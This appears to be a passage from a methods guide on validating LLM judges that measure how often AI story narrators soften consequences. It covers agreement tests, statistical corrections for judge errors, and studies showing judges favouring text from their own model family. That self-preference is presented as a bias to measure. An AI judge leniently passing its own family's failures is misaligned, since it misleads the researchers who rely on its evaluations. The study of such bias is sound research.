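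Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success depended on what the annotators were labelling. For images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge that labels softened consequences should likewise be tested separately on rescues, downgraded injuries and second chances.

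Rare events are a serious problem for this test. If three coders agree perfectly on 100 moments, five of them softened, a judge that always answers "not softened" ties with each coder on 95 moments and does worse on five. Each coder then scores 1.00 and the judge scores 0.95. That difference is small enough for the judge to win against all three coders at any of the suggested margins, so it would pass without finding a single softened moment. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, and a softening study should use it or a test based on chance-corrected agreement.

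### AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published such a test in November 2026. It asks how much agreement within a group of coders falls when the judge replaces one of them. The computer does the following:

1. Draw moments at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each moment, draw three of its human labels, and calculate alpha for the whole sample.
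3. Replace one of the three labels for each moment with the judge's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin.
5. Repeat the process several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much the human coders disagree:

margin = *c* × (*k*₀ ÷ *k*) × (1 − human alpha)

Here *k* is the number of labels drawn per moment, *k*₀ is the number for which Omar and colleagues calibrated the margin (three), and *c* is 0.1 by default. With three labels and a human alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed group's alpha may fall no lower than 0.56. With a human alpha of 0.90, it may fall by only 0.01.

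A judge that labels every item "not softened" would fail. If 5% of items are softened and the human coders' alpha is 0.60, replacing one coder with this judge would lower alpha to about 0.29.

AltRA-Test also doesn't require the same coders to label every moment, which suits a large project with a changing team. But every moment needs at least three human labels, so the rotating pairs that Halpin suggests would not be enough.

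Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%). With each judge's best prompt for the dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a judge several chances to pass. The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed when labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, but none did on a persuasion dataset.

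About 100 items were often enough, but Omar and colleagues found that yes-or-no labels require more. For softening, 100 moments at 5% prevalence would again contain only five events. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. The margin grows as the human coders disagree more, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

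### Why passing doesn't establish validity

Both tests use agreement among people as the standard, so a judge that follows the same faulty codebook rule as the coders can still pass. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as yes or no, the best possible judge in their test always gives the coders' majority label, even when that label is wrong. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the human coders.

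Some evidence suggests that a pass can indicate accuracy when the human labels are good. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets consists of simple images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as people on these images, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But people labelled those images with 94% accuracy, and nobody has a comparable set of known correct labels for softened consequences, such as a guard showing mercy.

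A judge can also pass overall but do poorly on part of the data. On a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. In a softening study, a judge could similarly pass on the full set of transcripts while missing many of one narrator's second chances.

The judge may also share the narrator's bias toward mild outcomes if the two models had similar training. The narrator would then let the climber go and the judge would label her release reasonable, so the measured softening rate would be too low for every narrator. Careful human labels can reveal this, unless the coders have also grown used to gentle stories, in which case the judge's leniency would raise its agreement with them.

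### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge may also be more lenient towards text from its own model family. No study has tested this on softening events, but recent work on other tasks gives reason to check for it.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies judges that give a yes or no on each criterion, much as a softening judge would. It uses criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or a program passes a test. It compares how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no favouritism.

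On the instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. On the programming tasks, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was 97% accurate on those tasks, so its ratio compares two small numbers of errors. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1.

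Pombal and colleagues also found more favouritism on negative criteria, where a "yes" counts against the model that wrote the text. "Was this consequence softened?" is one such criterion. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Judges tended to choose text that was easy for them to predict. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the effect comes from familiarity.

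Other results are mixed, so researchers have to test their own judge for self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with frontier models as judges, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

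Awuni and colleagues also show that a judge's bias toward its own model family should be measured by comparing judges on the same answers. When they did this, Qwen and Yi showed the same bias of 0.076. When they instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, Qwen appeared strongly biased (0.160) and Yi appeared unbiased (−0.004), because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

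A softening study can do the same by having judges from both families label the same moments. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Judge from family X | Judge from family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator from family X | 20% | 26% |
| Narrator from family Y | 30% | 28% |

Judge X finds much less softening in its own family's stories than in Y's, but narrator X may really soften less. Comparing the two judges on the same narrator, across each row, is more informative. Judge X reports 6 points less softening than judge Y for narrator X, and 2 points more for narrator Y. If judge X were just more lenient overall, it would have reported less for both. Averaged over the two narrators, the judge from the narrator's own family reports 4 points less softening than the other judge.

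Researchers should also remove the narrator's name from the transcript. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as written by the judge or by another model biases the verdict. But hiding the name or using a judge from another model family won't help if all the models share a preference for mild outcomes. Every rate in the table would then be too low, even though the table would look normal.

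### Transcripts with known answers

Researchers can test for a shared preference by writing transcripts in which they control whether the consequence is softened. They start from one scene and change only what determines the answer. Suppose the author's rules say that any fall of more than ten metres onto stone is fatal and that an awning can break a fall. The climber's scene then has three versions:

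| What the earlier turns establish | What happens after she slips | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Bare stone below | An awning catches her, and she sprains a wrist | Softened |
| Bare stone below | She hits the stone and dies | Not softened |
| A sturdy awning below | The awning catches her, and she sprains a wrist | Not softened |

The first two versions test whether the judge detects an outcome that is too mild. The first and third have the same ending, so a judge that labels every lucky escape as softened will fail on the third. The stated rules determine how severe the outcome should be. Without them, the answer key would depend on the researchers' own sense of how bad a fall should be. Second chances need similar rules, such as a rule that the guards never release a prisoner without payment.

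The versions should be about the same length, and their tone shouldn't reveal the label. Some softened endings should describe blood and pain at length, while some deaths should be described quietly. Otherwise a judge that relies on imagery, as Sui and colleagues' judge did with the lighthouse keeper, could score well. People who don't know the intended labels should also check every version, because a writer may accidentally include a reason for the mild outcome.

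The judge labels each version separately, in random order and mixed with ordinary transcripts. Researchers then count how many scenes it labels correctly in all three versions. A judge that always answers "not softened" gets two thirds of the individual labels right but does not get all three right for any scene.

A judge that misses many softened endings but rarely raises a false alarm may share the narrator's tendency to favour them, or it may have overlooked a fact. Asking it about the facts separately helps distinguish the two causes. If it correctly answers that the fall was twelve metres, that the rule makes such a fall fatal and that no earlier turn mentioned an awning, yet still calls the outcome fair, then it has read the scene correctly but applied too lenient a standard.

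Researchers can use the same transcripts to test for family bias if several models write the endings to the same specifications. They can adapt Pombal and colleagues' ratio by dividing the share of softened endings the judge misses when its own model family wrote them by the share it misses when unrelated families did. If the judge misses 15% of its own family's softened endings and 10% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. With 100 softened endings in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 700 in each group.

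Written test scenes are usually clearer than real play, where the rule may be vague and the relevant sentence may be forty turns back. A judge that fails on the written scenes isn't ready to replace a coder, but one that does well may still miss softening in ordinary transcripts, so its sensitivity has to be measured on the human-labelled test set.

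## How are softening rates corrected for the judge's mistakes?

A judge can agree well with people and still report the wrong softening rate. In an earlier example, two judges each had a kappa of 0.68, but one reported a rate of 7.0% and the other 12.4% when the true rate was 10%. Researchers can correct the rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, or if people have labelled a random sample of the same moments.

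A judge that ranks things correctly can still exaggerate the differences between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked versions of program code much as a human rater did, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap it found between raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, and the error may have been the rater's.

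### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged rate is the share of at-risk moments that the judge labels as softened. It includes the softening events that the judge finds and the fair outcomes that it mislabels. Specificity is the share of fair outcomes that it labels correctly, just as sensitivity is the share of softening events. Therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

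Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's errors from a random 10% of the votes and corrected its results on the other 90%. The correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage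 points wide on average.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge tells softened outcomes from fair ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When it is close to 0, a small error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity causes a large error in the corrected rate.

The formula can also give an impossible rate. With a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.97 and a flagged rate of 2%, the corrected rate is −1.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of scientific peer review, replaced negative results with zero.

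### How a correction can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge flags 10% of model A's at-risk moments as softened and 14% of model B's, so B appears to soften more. People then label a sample from each model and find that the judge makes different mistakes on the two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 10% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
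| Correction | 0.07 ÷ 0.57 | 0.09 ÷ 0.85 |
| Corrected rate | 12.3% | 10.6% |

In 1,000 of A's moments, the judge finds 74 of 123 softening events and adds 26 false alarms. In 1,000 of B's moments, it finds 95 of 106 and adds 45 false alarms. This difference could arise if A's softening is subtle, such as guards who give vague reasons for their mercy, while B's is obvious, such as a rescue by giant eagles.

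An imperfect judge pulls every rate towards the value at which its misses and false alarms cancel out:

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

That value is 7% for A and 33% for B. The flagged rate is too low for A, whose true rate is above 7%, and too high for B, whose true rate is below 33%.

Researchers might try to save labelling work by using one set of error rates for both models. With the averages, a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rates are 8.5% for A and 14.1% for B. The gap is still in the wrong direction, and it has grown from 4 points to 5.6. This follows from the formula, because with shared error rates

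corrected difference = difference in flagged rates ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any judge that is better than guessing but imperfect, a shared correction enlarges the difference and can never reverse it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. Two models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, and an LLM judge marked their work. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38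 for Qwen's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference between models. Sharing one correction across models can mislead even when that interval includes zero. On mathematics questions the interval included zero and the two models were really within 0.3 points of each other, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero. A softening study should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for every narrator.

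### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels every moment, people label a random sample, and the researchers add the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample to the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all moments + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

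Suppose the judge flags 14% of all moments. On the sample that people also labelled, the judge flags 13% and people flag 10%. The corrected estimate is then 14% + (10% − 13%) = 11%.

The sample has to be random and, as with the test set, nobody should have used it to improve the judge's prompt, or the correction will probably be too small. The human label can be a fraction. If three of five coders call a moment softened, researchers can enter 0.6 instead of using the majority label.

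A poor judge adds noise to this estimate. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight that controls how much the judge's labels count:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all moments − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example, a weight of 0 gives the human rate of 10%, a weight of 1 gives 11%, and a weight of 0.6 gives 10.6%. The software chooses the weight that should make the estimate most precise, so a judge that is little better than guessing gets a weight near 0.

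### How precise are the corrected rates?

Suppose people label 500 random moments from each of models A and B, and the judge alone labels another 5,000 from each. If the moments are independent, the approximate margins of error, in percentage points at 95% confidence, are as follows.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.9 | ±2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 | ±2.3 |
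| PPI++ | ±2.3 | ±1.9 |

For model A, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge. The corrected rates of 12.3% and 10.6% differ by only 1.7 points, and the Rogan–Gladen interval for that difference runs from about −3.0 to 6.4 points. The correction shows that the flagged rates are a poor guide to which model softens more, but we still can't conclude that A does. Even with PPI++, the researchers would need about three times as much data to establish a difference of this size.

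Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the samples are large and the judge is imperfect but better than guessing. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for a random 10% of each set, or 40 to 50 votes. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which covers almost every possible win rate.

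Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from human labels alone can be more precise than Rogan–Gladen estimates, even when the judge labels an unlimited number of items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must be at least about 0.85 for the judge to help when the true rate is 50%, and at least 0.96 when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

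They still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when the share of positive cases differs between the labelled sample and the full collection. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased if, for example, half the sample is softened but only a tenth of the full collection is. Rogan–Gladen does require the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, which is doubtful when researchers have added obvious rescues to the sample, because the judge finds those more easily. Researchers studying softening usually have all their transcripts before labelling begins, so they can draw a random sample for each narrator and use PPI++.

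With either method, the real margins will be wider than those in the table because moments from one transcript are not independent. Researchers should therefore resample whole transcripts here too.

### When some moments are more likely to be labelled

Researchers often want people to label more of the moments that are likely to be softened. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which allows this as long as the researchers know each moment's probability of selection and none has a probability of zero. It works as follows:

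1. People label the selected moments.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and any other useful information, such as the length of the scene. It makes predictions only for moments it did not learn from. In the simplest version, the judge's label serves as the prediction.
3. Each selected moment receives an adjusted label, which is the prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection. Every other moment keeps its prediction.
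4. The average of all these labels is the corrected rate. Researchers can also use them in a regression, for example to compare narrators while allowing for genre.

The earlier collection has 10,000 at-risk moments, 500 of them softened. A first-pass screen picked out 1,000 moments likely to be softened, and people labelled 200 of those and 450 of the other 9,000. Suppose the judge labels 480 of the 10,000 as softened (4.8%) and makes the following mistakes on the 650 moments that people labelled.

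| | Picked out by the screen | Not picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of selection | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Softening events the judge missed | 8 | 3 |
| Fair outcomes it called softened | 16 | 0 |
| Correction | (8 − 16) ÷ 0.20 = −40 | (3 − 0) ÷ 0.05 = +60 |

The corrected count is 480 − 40 + 60 = 500, or 5.0%. If the researchers had ignored the probabilities, they would have seen five more false alarms than misses among the 650 labelled moments and lowered the rate to 4.0%. The unweighted human labels alone would have given 13%. The corrected estimate depends heavily on three events that the judge missed, and if people had found only two of them, it would have been 4.8%.

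Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels need correction. In a simulation where the automatic labels were 90% accurate, the 95% intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various labels were in real datasets, with 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation dataset, the language model was 78% accurate, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9.0 points. Design-based supervised learning removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset where the model was only 57% accurate, the method's typical error was just 0.1 points lower than that of the human labels alone.

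### Does correction prevent false conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often automatic labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels led to a different result on the difference's statistical significance or direction.

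The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Missed differences were more common than false ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. The measure is also strict, since a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as wrong.

Even with an F1 above 0.93, some tasks led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between these wrong conclusions and how well human coders agreed, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still produce false conclusions. That test evaluates labels on individual items, whereas a comparison of two groups also depends on whether the model makes more mistakes in one group than the other.

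Researchers who used only 100 human-labelled texts found a false difference about 10% of the time. Mixing in uncorrected model labels raised this to 30–40%. Two corrections, design-based supervised learning and a similar method, greatly reduced false differences but missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, researchers reached a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. If a corrected comparison of two narrators finds no difference, that is therefore weak evidence that they soften equally often.

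### Errors that correction leaves in place

These methods correct the labels of the moments the judge lists, so they can't correct for at-risk moments it misses. Suppose people would list an average of 10 at-risk moments per transcript, 4 of them softened. If the judge lists only 8 on average, including 3.8 of the softened ones, its softening rate is 47.5% instead of 40%, even if it labels every listed moment correctly.

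To correct the softening rate, people draw up their own lists of at-risk moments for a random sample of whole transcripts. Suppose they list 10.2 moments per transcript, 4.1 of them softened, while the judge lists 8.2 and 3.9 for the same sample. Prediction-powered inference adds these differences to the judge's overall averages of 8 and 3.8. The corrected averages are 8 + (10.2 − 8.2) = 10 at-risk moments and 3.8 + (4.1 − 3.9) = 4 softened ones, so the corrected softening rate is 4/10, or 40%.

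*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing and has no false alarms, Rogan–Gladen gives a corrected rate of zero whatever the judge's sensitivity. Prediction-powered inference would at least give the rate that human reviewers found in the sample.

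The cause in this case was mostly poor design. The check did not use the LLM judge's quality scores, although the judge had noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The scoring scheme also had no category for mistakes in tracking an order, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". A softening judge whose prompt has no label for second chances could mislabel them in the same way. Researchers should look for problems like this before correcting the softening rates, because improving the prompt may help more than refining the correction formula.

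**Biased human labels.** All the corrections assume the human labels are correct. Suppose 12% of outcomes are softened, but the codebook wrongly counts any injury as a full consequence, so human coders label only 8% as softened. If the judge correctly reports 12%, prediction-powered inference will change the estimate to 12% + (8% − 12%) = 8%. More human labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Egami and colleagues list this dependence on accurate human labels as a limitation of their method.

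### When should people label again?

A correction applies to one judge, one narrator and one kind of story. When any of these changes, the error rates may change too.

| What has changed | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|
| The narrator's model or prompt | Have people label a random sample of its new moments |
| The genre, the rules or the way people play | Have people label a random sample of the new stories |
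| The judge's model or prompt | Rerun the judge on the existing human-labelled moments and estimate its errors again |
| The codebook | Have people relabel the moments that the new rule affects, then rerun the judge |

A new judge can behave very differently even when its prompt stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals that a pipeline selected as its top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so it could hardly distinguish between them. Fiedler notes that the old human labels remain usable after such a change, since researchers only have to collect the judge's answers again. But if they rewrote the prompt while looking at those labels, they need fresh ones.

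The regular reruns on a fixed part of the test set can reveal an unannounced update to the judge, and they also help explain a change in the flagged rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls this fixed part an anchor set. If the judge's answers on the anchor set shift, the judge has changed. When the flagged rate rises without such a shift, the cause is more likely the narrator or its players.

Anchors can't show that the judge is failing on a new kind of story, because they contain only old ones. For example, a narrator might start explaining every rescue with a prophecy that nobody mentioned before, and the judge might accept it each time. Only new human labels would reveal this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new items every week, and the judge's prompt is revised when its agreement with those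 labels falls. If softening occurred in 5% of moments, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 softening events, so researchers would have to combine several weeks of labels to detect a decline in the judge's sensitivity unless it was large.
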